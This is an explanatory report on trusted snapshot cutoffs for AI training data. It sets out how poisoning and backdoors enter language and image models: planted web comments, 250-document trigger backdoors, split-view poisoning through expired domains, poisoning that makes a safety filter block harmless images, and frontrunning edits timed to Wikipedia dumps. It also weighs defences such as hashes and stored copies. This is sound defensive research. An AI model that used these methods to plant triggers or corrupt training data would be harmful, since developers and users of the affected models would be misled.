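# Trusted snapshot cutoffs for AI training data: weighing recent data against protection from tampering

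## What a trusted snapshot cutoff is and what it protects against

A trusted snapshot cutoff is a rule that a developer trains an AI model only on copies of web pages, images and other files that an archive had captured by a chosen date and has kept unaltered since. It is meant to protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data to make the model misbehave in a way the attacker wants.

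A trusted snapshot cutoff depends on archives of the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies part of the web roughly once a month and gives away each copy as a snapshot, which is made over a known period and not meant to change afterwards. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a typical snapshot, for which the crawler, a program that requests pages one after another, ran from 7 to 20 August and stored 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Developers of language models combine many such snapshots and usually want recent ones, since a model learns nothing in training about events after its data ends. A trusted cutoff gives up some of that recent knowledge in return for protection that depends on where an attacker can act.

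### From web page to model

Suppose a small-town cycling club has a guide to repairing hub gears on its website. Outsiders have the most opportunity to tamper with the page before any crawler has copied it. Whoever runs the site can write anything on it, and so can anyone who steals the password or buys the web address after the club forgets to renew it. Often nobody needs to break in, because any visitor can add a paragraph if the guide has a comment box. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that such comments are generally in the same plain HTML that a crawler stores. They estimated that an attacker who posted comments at scale could reach more documents than Wikipedia supplies to the training corpus they examined.

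Then the crawler arrives and stores whatever the server returns at that moment, along with the address and the time. The archive's operator decides which pages to visit, so an attacker cannot make the crawler visit a page, though some sources are copied on such a regular schedule that an attacker can time an edit to it. Once the copy is in the snapshot, ordinary outsiders can no longer change it. If the club deletes a malicious comment the next morning, the stored copy will still contain it. To change the copy, somebody would have to tamper with the archive's files or with the developer's download of them.

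The remaining steps happen on the developer's own machines. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for each stage. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024. They extracted the readable text and removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, repetitive pages and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. They then removed exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes that are the same for identical texts, which cut the remaining documents by two thirds. Removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion web documents. The team drew about three quarters of their training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from these documents (a token is a word or a piece of one).

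An outsider cannot change these steps but can prepare for them. Graf and colleagues point out that filters of this kind judge whole documents. Their designers built these filters to remove junk, not to detect planted text. Some developers publish their filters, so an attacker can test a draft on them before posting it.

When the Olmo 3 pipeline found several near-identical documents, it kept the one with the latest crawl date. Suppose somebody slipped a sentence into the hub-gear guide in 2024. The pipeline could well treat the altered copy as near-identical to a clean copy from 2020 and keep the altered one. A 2022 cutoff would exclude the altered copy and leave the clean one.

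### Poisoning, backdoors and the size of the haystack

Some poisoning gives a model a general bias. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that praised one car maker, aircraft maker or vaccine over its rival, and the models then assigned a higher likelihood to statements favouring the praised name. A tester who thinks to ask about car makers can find a bias like that.

A backdoor is harder to find. It is bad behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. To measure how much planted text a backdoor requires, they trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed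 in documents that each consisted of an innocent opening, a trigger and random gibberish. A hundred such documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a catastrophe, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the figure of 250 needs testing before anyone applies it to a large commercial model and a subtler backdoor. The more useful result for judging a cutoff is that the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and it hardly protected them. So a developer who takes 95% of the data from before a trusted date and 5% from last month has not removed 95% of the risk, because 5% of a corpus of billions of documents can easily contain a few hundred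 bad ones.

A developer could not realistically check all the data by reading it. At one minute per page, the August 2026 snapshot alone would take one person about 18,000 working years. Reading a random sample would probably miss the tampering too. If 250 of the 9.7 billion documents that the Olmo 3 team had after cleaning were poisoned, that would be one in 39 million. A team that read a million documents at random would have roughly a 2.5% chance of coming across even one, and would then have to recognise it as poisoned.

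### Five dates for one page

Discussions of training data often use the word "cutoff" for several different dates. The table lists all of these dates for the hub-gear guide, with invented values.

| Date | The hub-gear guide | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3 May 2019, with a visitor's comment from 9 March 2023 | The page itself, which can display any date its owner likes |
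| Capture | 14 August 2024 | The crawler's clock |
| Download | 10 February 2026 | The developer's records |
| Reported knowledge cutoff | October 2024 | The developer's announcement |
| Trusted cutoff | 31 December 2024 | The developer's rule about which copies to admit |

The writing date, which is what most people mean by a text's age, is a poor basis for a security rule. One page can have several, and anyone can type "2015" at the top of an article they wrote this morning. The capture date is much harder for the page's author to fake because someone else recorded it. Common Crawl's index lists when each page was fetched and where the copy is stored in the archive files, according to a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts a mirror of the archive. A capture on 14 August 2024 shows that the text existed by then, but not that it was new. About two thirds of the pages in the August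 2026 snapshot came from addresses that Common Crawl had visited before.

The download date in the table is more than a year after the trusted cutoff, but this does no harm as long as the file downloaded in February 2026 is the copy from August 2024. If a developer instead requested the live page from the club's server on 10 February 2026, that would be a new capture, and the page would fail the rule even if its text had not changed.

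The reported knowledge cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data. In the example it is October 2024 because the developer's newest snapshot ended then, although the rule would have admitted copies until the end of December. Users read this date as a guide to how current the model is, but it is only a rough guide. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used web pages up to December 2024 but Wikipedia from March 2023 and a collection of scientific papers from April 2023. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of somebody who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023. The model knows the 2022 version of the tax code best, so its effective cutoff for that source is 2022.

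Unlike a knowledge cutoff, a trusted cutoff defines which copies of the data the developer is prepared to rely on. If a developer has a trusted cutoff of December 2024 but reports a knowledge cutoff of June 2025, some of the data came in outside the rule, and how that happened is worth investigating.

Lawmakers have begun to ask for some of these dates. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) says developers must publish the period in which they collected the data and the date they first used a dataset in development. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to give the collection period for data they scraped from the web. These disclosures help outsiders check a reported cutoff, but they cannot show that the copies stayed intact in the meantime.

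### When a cutoff protects

Write *T* for the trusted cutoff, *t* for the time at which the archive captured a page, and *a* for the time at which an attacker first changed that page, if anyone ever did. A cutoff protects a model from that page under three conditions:

1. The copy existed by the date, so *t* is no later than *T*.
2. Nobody has altered the copy since, so the file that the developer trains on is the file that the archive captured.
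3. No attacker had planted anything before the date. Strictly, what matters for a single page is that *a* comes after *t*.

Content swapped after the cutoff date breaks the requirement that the copy existed by that date. Many image collections are URL-list datasets, which give web addresses and labels and leave each user to download the images. The list may be from 2021, but the developer's training copy is as new as the download. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting attack split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes what a listed address returns after the dataset's makers have looked at it. A simpler attack is to put a false date on a new text, which works if the developer sorts texts by their printed dates instead of their capture dates.

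Tampering with stored files breaks the requirement that the copy has stayed the same. The attacker needs access to the archive, a mirror of it or the developer's own disks, which is much harder than posting a comment. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, can reveal this tampering. SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The archive computes and publishes the hash *H(x)* of the captured file *x*. The developer computes *H(x′)* for the file *x′* that arrived and discards the file if the hashes differ. This check won't catch an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash.

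Early planting violates the requirement that no attacker tampered with the page before the snapshot, and neither archives nor hashes help against it. If the comment of 9 March 2023 under the hub-gear guide contains a trigger phrase, and the crawler copied it faithfully in August 2024, then the capture date is genuine, the hash matches, and the cutoff of December 2024 lets it in. A malicious edit that lasted only minutes would also get in if the crawler copied the page during those minutes. Carlini and colleagues say that a general web crawl has no trusted "golden" snapshot and no trusted curator who can detect malicious edits. A trusted snapshot cutoff therefore relies on trust in the archive's custody of the copies and can't guarantee that the people who wrote the pages were honest.

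We can therefore never be certain that a snapshot meets this last requirement, but the case that it does is stronger for older snapshots. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They also searched two image datasets for web addresses that had changed hands and begun to return different pictures, and found nothing malicious. This is modest evidence, because they looked for one kind of attack and a careful attacker leaves few traces. But it fits the common-sense view that few people tried to poison language models before those models mattered much.

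A cutoff on web snapshots does not protect the smaller set of examples that developers use to fine-tune a model after the main training run. These examples often come from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors.

### What a later date costs

A later cutoff brings in newer knowledge, but also text from a period when more people had reasons to influence models. By 2025, Common Crawl was telling businesses on its blog that a presence in AI training data had become as vital as search rankings once were. In its July 2026 snapshot, it examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which website owners put up for language models to read, and found that a few contained prompt injections, meaning text intended to hijack a model that reads it. None of this is a planted backdoor, but clearly more people now write web text for models to read, and attackers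 are harder to pick out among them than they would have been in 2019.

A later cutoff also leaves defenders less time to find tampering. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors of the English Wikipedia undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Wikipedia is watched unusually closely, though, and a cycling club may take years to notice a strange comment on its site, or never notice it. If a developer starts training on 1 January 2027 with a cutoff at the end of November 2026, the model can learn about the autumn of 2026, but defenders have had only a month to search the data for tampering. A cutoff at the end of 2022 gives them four years, but the model misses four years of events, software and research.

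Existing models already have some delay of this kind because building them takes time. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), published in April, describes a model whose web data runs up to October 2025. For Olmo 3, the delay between the last web snapshot and the report was close to a year. A delay improves security only if somebody uses it to look for planted text and the developer removes what they find, because a snapshot keeps a malicious comment even after the website deletes it.

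## Web addresses whose content is replaced after a dataset lists them

Many large collections of captioned images are URL-list datasets, which store a web address and a caption for each image but not the image itself. They are vulnerable to split-view poisoning because everyone who trains on them has to download the images again, and the content at those addresses may have been replaced since the dataset listed them.

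### How a stranger's picture gets into an old dataset

The makers of these tables generally start with Common Crawl. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes how they extract image addresses from the archived pages, along with the alt text, a short description that a website's author writes for people who cannot see the picture. They then download the pictures, filter the pairs, and publish the remaining addresses and descriptions without the pictures.

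Suppose that in 2021 a cycling club's website had a photograph with the caption "three-speed hub gear". The makers of a dataset download the photograph, check that it matches the caption, and list its address and caption in their table. In 2023 the club disbands and stops paying for its domain name. Registrars only lease domain names, so somebody else can take this one when the lease runs out. The new holder's server can then return any picture in response to requests for the club's photograph. A developer who downloads the dataset's images in 2026 gets the new holder's picture with the club's caption.

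The takeover doesn't change the published table, and the new holder can't edit its captions or add rows. But the new holder doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every request after the takeover gets the new file. Developers who downloaded the pictures before 2023 are safe. The filters used by the dataset's makers don't protect developers who downloaded them later, because the makers ran those filters on the original photograph.

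A developer with a trusted cutoff at the end of 2021 might mistakenly admit this picture because the dataset's makers looked at the club's photograph in 2021, even though the new file was captured in 2026.

Even a dataset's makers download each image after Common Crawl captured the page it appeared on. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* points out that the owner of the address may have replaced the image by then. So a developer who dates images by the Common Crawl snapshot that supplied their addresses will date some of them too early. The safe date is the day somebody downloaded the image and kept the file or its hash.

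### How many listed images were on expired domains

Most of the evidence comes from a study that Carlini and colleagues put online in 2023 and presented at a security conference in 2024. They examined three datasets of faces and seven of captioned images, and counted a domain as expired if it no longer existed in the domain name system in either May or August 2022. Their download counts are lower bounds.

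| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | not given |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 29 |
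| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 15 |

Older datasets generally had a larger share of images on expired domains, although COYO-700M had twice the share of the older LAION-400M. LAION-400M's share was 0.71%, or about 2.9 million images. Only some of the expired domains were for sale. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of either LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000) would have cost $60 a year.

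New datasets are vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues were still working on their paper when COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, and they checked it that day. Domains that anyone could have bought for less than 1,000 dollars hosted 0.1% of its images. Collecting the dataset had taken almost a year, and some of the first domains visited had expired before it was finished.

Replacing the content at these addresses matters mainly if people are still downloading the datasets. To find out whether they are, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that reached them, answering each request for an image with an error message. About 15 million requests arrived every month. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains, and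 if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the purchased domains. By this strict count, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. About 77% of the traffic had the signature of img2dataset, a program that downloads images from lists of addresses.

People were still using img2dataset to download the images on such lists in 2026. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes using it on DataComp, a collection from 2023, to write new captions for the pictures. By 3 April 2026, they had tried 372 million addresses and received a file from 76.1%. Another 2.9%, almost 11 million addresses, failed because the domain name was unknown. That figure isn't directly comparable with the table, because a name lookup can also fail for temporary reasons and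 some of these domains may not be for sale. Still, it suggests that lapsed domains remain common enough to worry about.

### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets, Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M, for real attacks. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions, and among its domains with more than ten images they found one that a speculator had bought and that now returned an advertisement to anyone who requested an image. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more domains with changed images, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily, their owners were the same, and the websites had saved the images in a new format.

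Carlini and colleagues did not have the original files for LAION-400M, only the numerical summaries that an image model had computed from them. By August 2022, nine months after the release, these summaries had changed noticeably for 183 million images, or 45% of the dataset. The researchers sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found many that were for sale or still with their first owners, but none that looked malicious.

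The search of Conceptual Captions was fairly thorough. The LAION search was much less so, because 4.2 million domains had at least one changed image and nobody could inspect them all. Security agencies have since become more definite about poisoning in general. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. Its short case study names no dataset or method, so it is weak evidence about expired domains.

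### A test with 1,000 replaced images

Earlier experiments, on datasets of about 3 million images, let the attacker choose both the pictures and the captions. Carlini and colleagues therefore used LAION-400M to test a weaker attack, in which the attacker controls the pictures but not the captions. They replaced pictures only in their own copy of the dataset.

They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with descriptions. It turns an image *I* into a list of numbers *f(I)* and a text *c* into a list *g(c)*, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and the text appear together in the data. To classify a picture, the user compares it with the names of all the candidate categories and takes the best match:

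*category(I)* = the *c* for which cos(*f(I)*, *g(c)*) is largest,

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated.

For the first goal, the researchers picked ten categories, such as "apple", and an unrelated picture for each. They then put the picture for "apple" in 1,000 rows whose captions contained that word, which is 0.00025% of the dataset. Training repeatedly pairs this picture with captions about apples, so *f(I)* moves towards *g*("apple"). For 60% of the targets, the trained model put the picture in the wrong category that the researchers wanted.

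The second goal was to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, block harmless pictures. The filter uses the same kind of comparison and blocks any image too similar to a concept on a forbidden list. Carlini and colleagues paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION had labelled unsafe. The filter then blocked 90% of them.

With ten pictures per goal, these percentages are rough. Each successful attack also affected one particular picture, and the model could still recognise apples in general. A developer who removed duplicate images after downloading would probably have caught a thousand copies of the same file, although an attacker could vary the copies. The experiment does show that honest captions are no protection. The 60 dollars also looks like more than enough, since it would have bought about forty times as many pictures as one of these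 attacks used.

### A hash for every image

Carlini and colleagues propose adding a column to the table with the SHA-256 hash of each image, which the makers compute when they first download it. A developer who checks the hashes would then accept the club's photograph and reject the new holder's picture. The column would take up little space. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for all 12.8 billion images in DataComp's largest pool would fill about 410 gigabytes, while the images themselves take up 450 terabytes, according to DataComp's instructions for users.

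A hash also lets the developer admit a fresh download that the cutoff rule would otherwise reject as a new capture. If a file downloaded in 2026 matches a hash that someone trustworthy recorded in 2021, it is the same file that existed in 2021.

This depends on when the makers computed the hash and what they hashed. A hash from 2024 would only confirm that the new holder's picture had not changed since 2024. NCSC-NZ's guidance also warns that hashes do not reveal changes made before publication. LAION-5B, the collection of more than five billion pairs that includes the three largest datasets in the table, at first came with hashes of the address and caption text, which an attacker cannot change, but not of the image.

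The main drawback of checking hashes is that it discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the original dataset, matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed. Websites routinely resize, crop or compress their pictures, and any of these changes alters the hash.

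It is less clear how much losing these images hurts the finished model, because Carlini and colleagues counted the lost images but did not measure the effect on accuracy. A developer with a very large pool may be able to lose many images without much harm. Gabriel Ilharco, one of DataComp's organisers, told users worried about failed downloads that half of an unfiltered pool trained models nearly as well as the whole. But that held for samples from the same distribution, and images that pass a hash check may well not be such a sample, because they come disproportionately from websites that nobody has redesigned. For a small dataset like Conceptual Captions, losing two thirds is probably serious in any case.

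### Why a more forgiving hash does not work

One compromise is a perceptual hash, which stays the same or nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. With them, a developer could keep many of the 1.8 million changed images and still reject a picture of something else.

Perceptual hashing works well against accidents, but an attacker can adapt. Unlike SHA-256, a perceptual hash has to accept many different files as the same picture. An attacker can make small adjustments to the picture they want the model to learn until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Researchers had already fooled several such hashes this way when Carlini and colleagues concluded that perceptual hashes would preserve more data but would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

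Joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, published in May 2025 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025), handles changed files differently. It advises dataset makers to download the images again periodically and to remove any changed item or flag it for review. This would catch a crude replacement. But the makers of Conceptual Captions would have had 1.8 million pictures to review, which would take 500 hours at one second each, and a careful attacker's picture might pass such a quick check.

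### Is this a new weakness or just carelessness?

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but wrote that the attack is effective "only in situations where standard integrity protection measures are absent". They thought it exposed no flaw in any established security mechanism and no new, underexplored vulnerability. Checking hashes prevents the attack, and security engineers have known about hashes for decades.

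Carlini and colleagues agreed about the condition and replied that it applied to every large dataset of the past decade. They compared it with SQL injection, an old attack in which the attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers have a complete defence against that too, but still forget to use it. Three more datasets of web images had appeared without hashes since the first version of the paper. They also admitted that the omission was sometimes deliberate. When they alerted the makers of LAION-400M, the makers only made hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

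The reviewers seem right about the science, because there was no new finding about hashes. For a developer deciding what to download, the reply to the reviewers matters more, because people will be tempted not to use a defence that discards two thirds of the data.

### Who checks hashes in 2025 and 2026

After the warning, the makers of six of the ten datasets (the four LAION collections and the two Conceptual Captions ones) added SHA-256 hashes of their images. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the dataset of the same name, lists a SHA-256 hash for each image with the explanation "Safeguard for data poisoning".

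Yet the usual tools for downloading these datasets do not compare the hashes unless the user asks them to. Carlini and colleagues contributed a checking option to img2dataset. According to the program's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, version 1.47.0 computes a SHA-256 hash of every image by default, but the option that compares it with the published hash is off by default. The documentation recommends this option to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will also discard some good images. Someone who sees SHA-256 hashes in the output might wrongly assume that the program had checked them.

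DataComp's download script runs img2dataset. The script's instructions cover how much disk space to reserve and how to get more downloads to succeed, but they do not mention a hash check. The img2dataset call that one user copied from the script in July 2023 does not include one either. So most people who follow the instructions will probably never use the safeguard that the paper describes.

Oh and colleagues almost certainly did not check hashes when they downloaded the images. They don't list hash mismatches among the main reasons they lost images, and the smallest reason they list accounts for 2.9% of addresses. If Conceptual Captions is any guide, a hash check three years after DataComp's release would have rejected far more than that. This is less dangerous than it sounds, because they wrote new captions for whatever images they received. But they published the captions without the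 images, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download the images from the same addresses again.

Other recent projects check that a file arrives, not that it is the file originally listed. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M, a list of photographs of disasters and accidents. It confirms that each image is complete, rejects error pages disguised as images, and tries another address when one fails. A complete and valid picture from a domain's new owner would pass these checks. For *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers sampled 10,000 pairs from a version of LAION-5B and checked only whether each server reported the file as available, which an attacker's server would also do.

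Programmers who write their own downloader have had to add the check themselves. *HashChecker*, a component of the popular machine-learning library PyTorch, compares files with a list of hashes that the programmer supplies, but the maintainers marked the whole family of components for deletion in 2024. Files that a dataset's makers host themselves are easier to verify. In *File checksums* (jwkirchenbauer), a discussion on Hugging Face, a member of the company's staff explains that it stores each large file under its SHA-256 hash, so anyone can verify a download. For a URL-list dataset, though, the hosted file is the list, so verifying it doesn't show whether the pictures at those URLs have changed.

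### What a stored copy fixes, and why so few people publish one

A developer who downloaded the images by the cutoff date and kept them doesn't need to visit the addresses again, so it no longer matters who owns the domains. In the Conceptual Captions example, the copy from 2018 still has all 3.3 million images, including the 1.8 million that websites have since altered and the 0.4 million that have vanished. A hash check gives the same protection against replaced images but leaves only 1.1 million of them, so a stored copy is much better for developers who made one in time. A stored copy doesn't protect against images replaced before the download, which could have happened with COYO-700M during its year of collection.

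A missing copy is hard to replace later. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a privacy audit of DataComp's image pool, searched the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, for 1,000 addresses that no longer returned an image and found records of only 21.3% of them.

Despite the advantages of stored copies, the makers of datasets keep publishing lists of addresses, partly because images take up so much space. DataComp's table of addresses and captions for its largest pool takes up 3 terabytes, and the images take up 150 times as much. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the images in its smallest pool come to 450 gigabytes, which would fit on a good laptop. A user, vtddggg (2023), made this point in *How to deal with images that cannot be downloaded?* and asked the organisers to publish the smallest pool as files. Ilharco declined, explaining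 that they had designed the dataset as an index so that an image deleted at its source also disappears from the dataset, and that creating public copies would be "problematic".

*Theia* gives copyright and bandwidth as the reasons Incidents1M is a list of web addresses rather than a set of files. Some material is also illegal to possess. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts how LAION withdrew 2,236 links from LAION-5B after investigators found suspected images of child sexual abuse at some of its addresses. LAION could do this by deleting rows from the list. If it had distributed the files, it would have been distributing the suspected images themselves.

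Privacy is the strongest reason to distribute a list of web addresses, since people who take down a photograph of themselves also remove it from every future download of the dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* gives some hint that this happens. Images that had become unavailable showed slightly more faces on average than those that remained, and captions mentioning invoices, credit cards or social security numbers had slightly higher failure rates. The differences are small and could have other causes. Split-view poisoning also relies on content being changeable after the list is published, and it is difficult to see how a public list could let people remove their photographs without also allowing this attack, unless developers check hashes.

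A private copy avoids some of these difficulties, because a developer can store images for its own training without distributing them. The developer is still responsible for copyright compliance and for the personal information it keeps. It can honour removal requests without weakening the cutoff, since deleting a stored file adds no new data. However, outsiders cannot inspect a private copy, and academic groups that cannot afford to store hundreds of terabytes will keep using lists of web addresses.

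Romain Beaumont, who wrote img2dataset, doubts that a fixed public collection of web images is worth pursuing. In the discussion that vtddggg started, he argued in January 2024 that researchers should adapt their training methods to a constantly changing web and to laws that restrict redistribution. He suggested testing whether two downloads are equivalent by estimating whether they have the same distribution. That may be good enough for comparing research results, but it would fail as a defence against tampering, because replacing 1,000 images out of 408 million leaves the distribution practically unchanged. Beaumont did suggest one way to get billions of images that would stay available for years, which is to build a service that hosts only pictures permanently in the public domain and to pay people to contribute.

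## Tampering that gets into the snapshot itself

A stored copy protects a developer from later changes to a page, but it also preserves any poison that was there when the archive captured it. Wikimedia's engineers now publish SHA-256 hashes with their newest exports of Wikipedia, according to *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* on Phabricator, their work-tracking website. These hashes cannot reveal the poison, because a file that contains a malicious edit also has a valid hash.

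To get text into a snapshot, an attacker has to add it to a page before the archive copies that page, and nobody can remove it before then. Success depends mainly on timing on Wikipedia, where volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but timing hardly matters on a neglected blog.

### Edits made just before a Wikipedia dump

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, forbids crawlers from copying the live site. It instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps, which AI developers train on. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the training words for BERT, an influential language model from 2018. Its share of newer datasets is much smaller. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. That is still millions of articles, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor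 with just 250 documents.

Vandalism added to an article at a random time will probably not end up in a dump. If editors remove it after ten minutes and a dump copies the article once every two weeks, the chance that the dump includes it is about one in 2,000.

An attacker who knows roughly when the dump will copy the article has much better odds. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning. The attacker makes a malicious edit shortly before the copy, and an editor undoes it soon after the copy. The live article is clean again, but the edit remains in the dump and in every dataset later made from that dump.

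### What Carlini and colleagues measured in 2022

In 2022, Wikimedia began a dump of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each dump took nearly a day. The software copied articles in a fixed order and at about the same speed each time, so Carlini and colleagues could use earlier dumps to predict when it would copy a particular article, in most cases to within about half an hour.

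They then examined all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 to see how long editors took to undo bad ones. About 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. To combine the two measurements, they gave each article *i* a score:

*s(i)* = 0 if the malicious edit might have come too late for the dump, and otherwise *s(i)* = 1 − *r(i)*,

where *r(i)* is the probability that editors would undo the edit before the dump copied the article. The average score over all articles was 6.5%. This is a conservative estimate. Carlini and colleagues knew only a range of possible copying times for each article, and they always assumed the end of the range that was worse for the attacker. That is probably the main reason why 6.5% is so far below 32%.

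They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and 22 of these Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Dumps of small Wikipedias finish sooner and change less from one to the next, which makes their timing easier to predict. Some of the lowest estimates, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may only reflect the method, because the range of possible copying times is wide where edits are rare. The result matters more for non-English languages than for English, since multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

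Carlini and colleagues took all of these figures from records of other people's edits, because they thought a live test would be unethical. They say that bans and limits on how fast one user can edit would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5% of the encyclopedia. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. Other simplifications make the estimate too low. They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, which makes editors look faster than they were, and they allowed the attacker only one attempt per article.

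An attacker doesn't need to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, though. At that success rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a dump would take nearly 4,000 edits. That many bad edits in one day would be hard to hide from Wikipedia's editors, but an attacker could spread them over several dumps if the developer combined the dumps. The 2022 study is good evidence that the weakness existed, but much weaker evidence of how far anyone could have exploited it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

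### How Wikimedia makes its dumps now

Wikimedia has since changed the process. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision on 12 January 2026 to publish a new kind of export and drop the mid-month dumps, so the old dumps now also appear once a month. Wikimedia has deprecated some of the old files, which means that users should stop relying on them, but not pages-articles. This file holds the current text of the articles without their talk pages, and language-model projects commonly start from it. An engineer wrote in the discussion that there was no plan to remove it from the old system.

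The new exports work differently. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, the engineers maintain an internal table with the current version of every page on every Wikimedia wiki and update it daily. On the first of the month, one program writes this table to files, and a second does the same for a table with every past version of every page. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* describes a test run in which the full history of the English Wikipedia took about 26 hours to export.

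It is unclear whether this makes frontrunning easier or harder. If the program reads a fixed state of the table, an article's place in the queue no longer affects which version the file contains, and the attacker would instead have to predict when the table updates. But a daily update could also be predictable. The 2022 figures don't apply to the new exports, and may not be accurate for pages-articles either, because Wikimedia moved the old system to new infrastructure in July 2025.

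Other people keep copies of Wikimedia's dumps long after Wikimedia deletes them. It does so after about six months, according to the description of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, which researchers uploaded to the data archive Dryad so that others could reproduce their work. In the discussion of OloffTheMeta's bug report *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (2025), a volunteer described sharing dumps as torrents and uploading them to the Internet Archive. A Wikimedia engineer thanked the volunteer and wrote, "the more backups and mirrors, the better". These copies protect against data loss, but they also mean that Wikimedia cannot recall a dump if somebody finds a malicious edit in it two years later.

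### Copying the articles in random order

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia could copy the articles in a random order, so that nobody could predict when a particular article's turn would come. Suppose that a dump takes *L* hours and that editors need *D* hours to undo a bad edit. The edit is then on the page for *D* of the *L* hours, and the dump copies it with probability *D*/*L*. Carlini and colleagues put the average *D* for the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. With a dump that takes 24 hours, the share of articles that escape is

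1 − *D*/*L* = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90.

So random order would protect about 90% of the articles that an attacker edits and let in about 10% of the malicious edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy, and 32% of reverts took over an hour. Compared with that 32%, random order would reduce the attacker's success by about two thirds. This comparison is fairer than one with their 6.5% estimate for the predictable dumps, because that estimate resolved uncertainty about the copying times against the attacker, and the 10% includes no such allowance.

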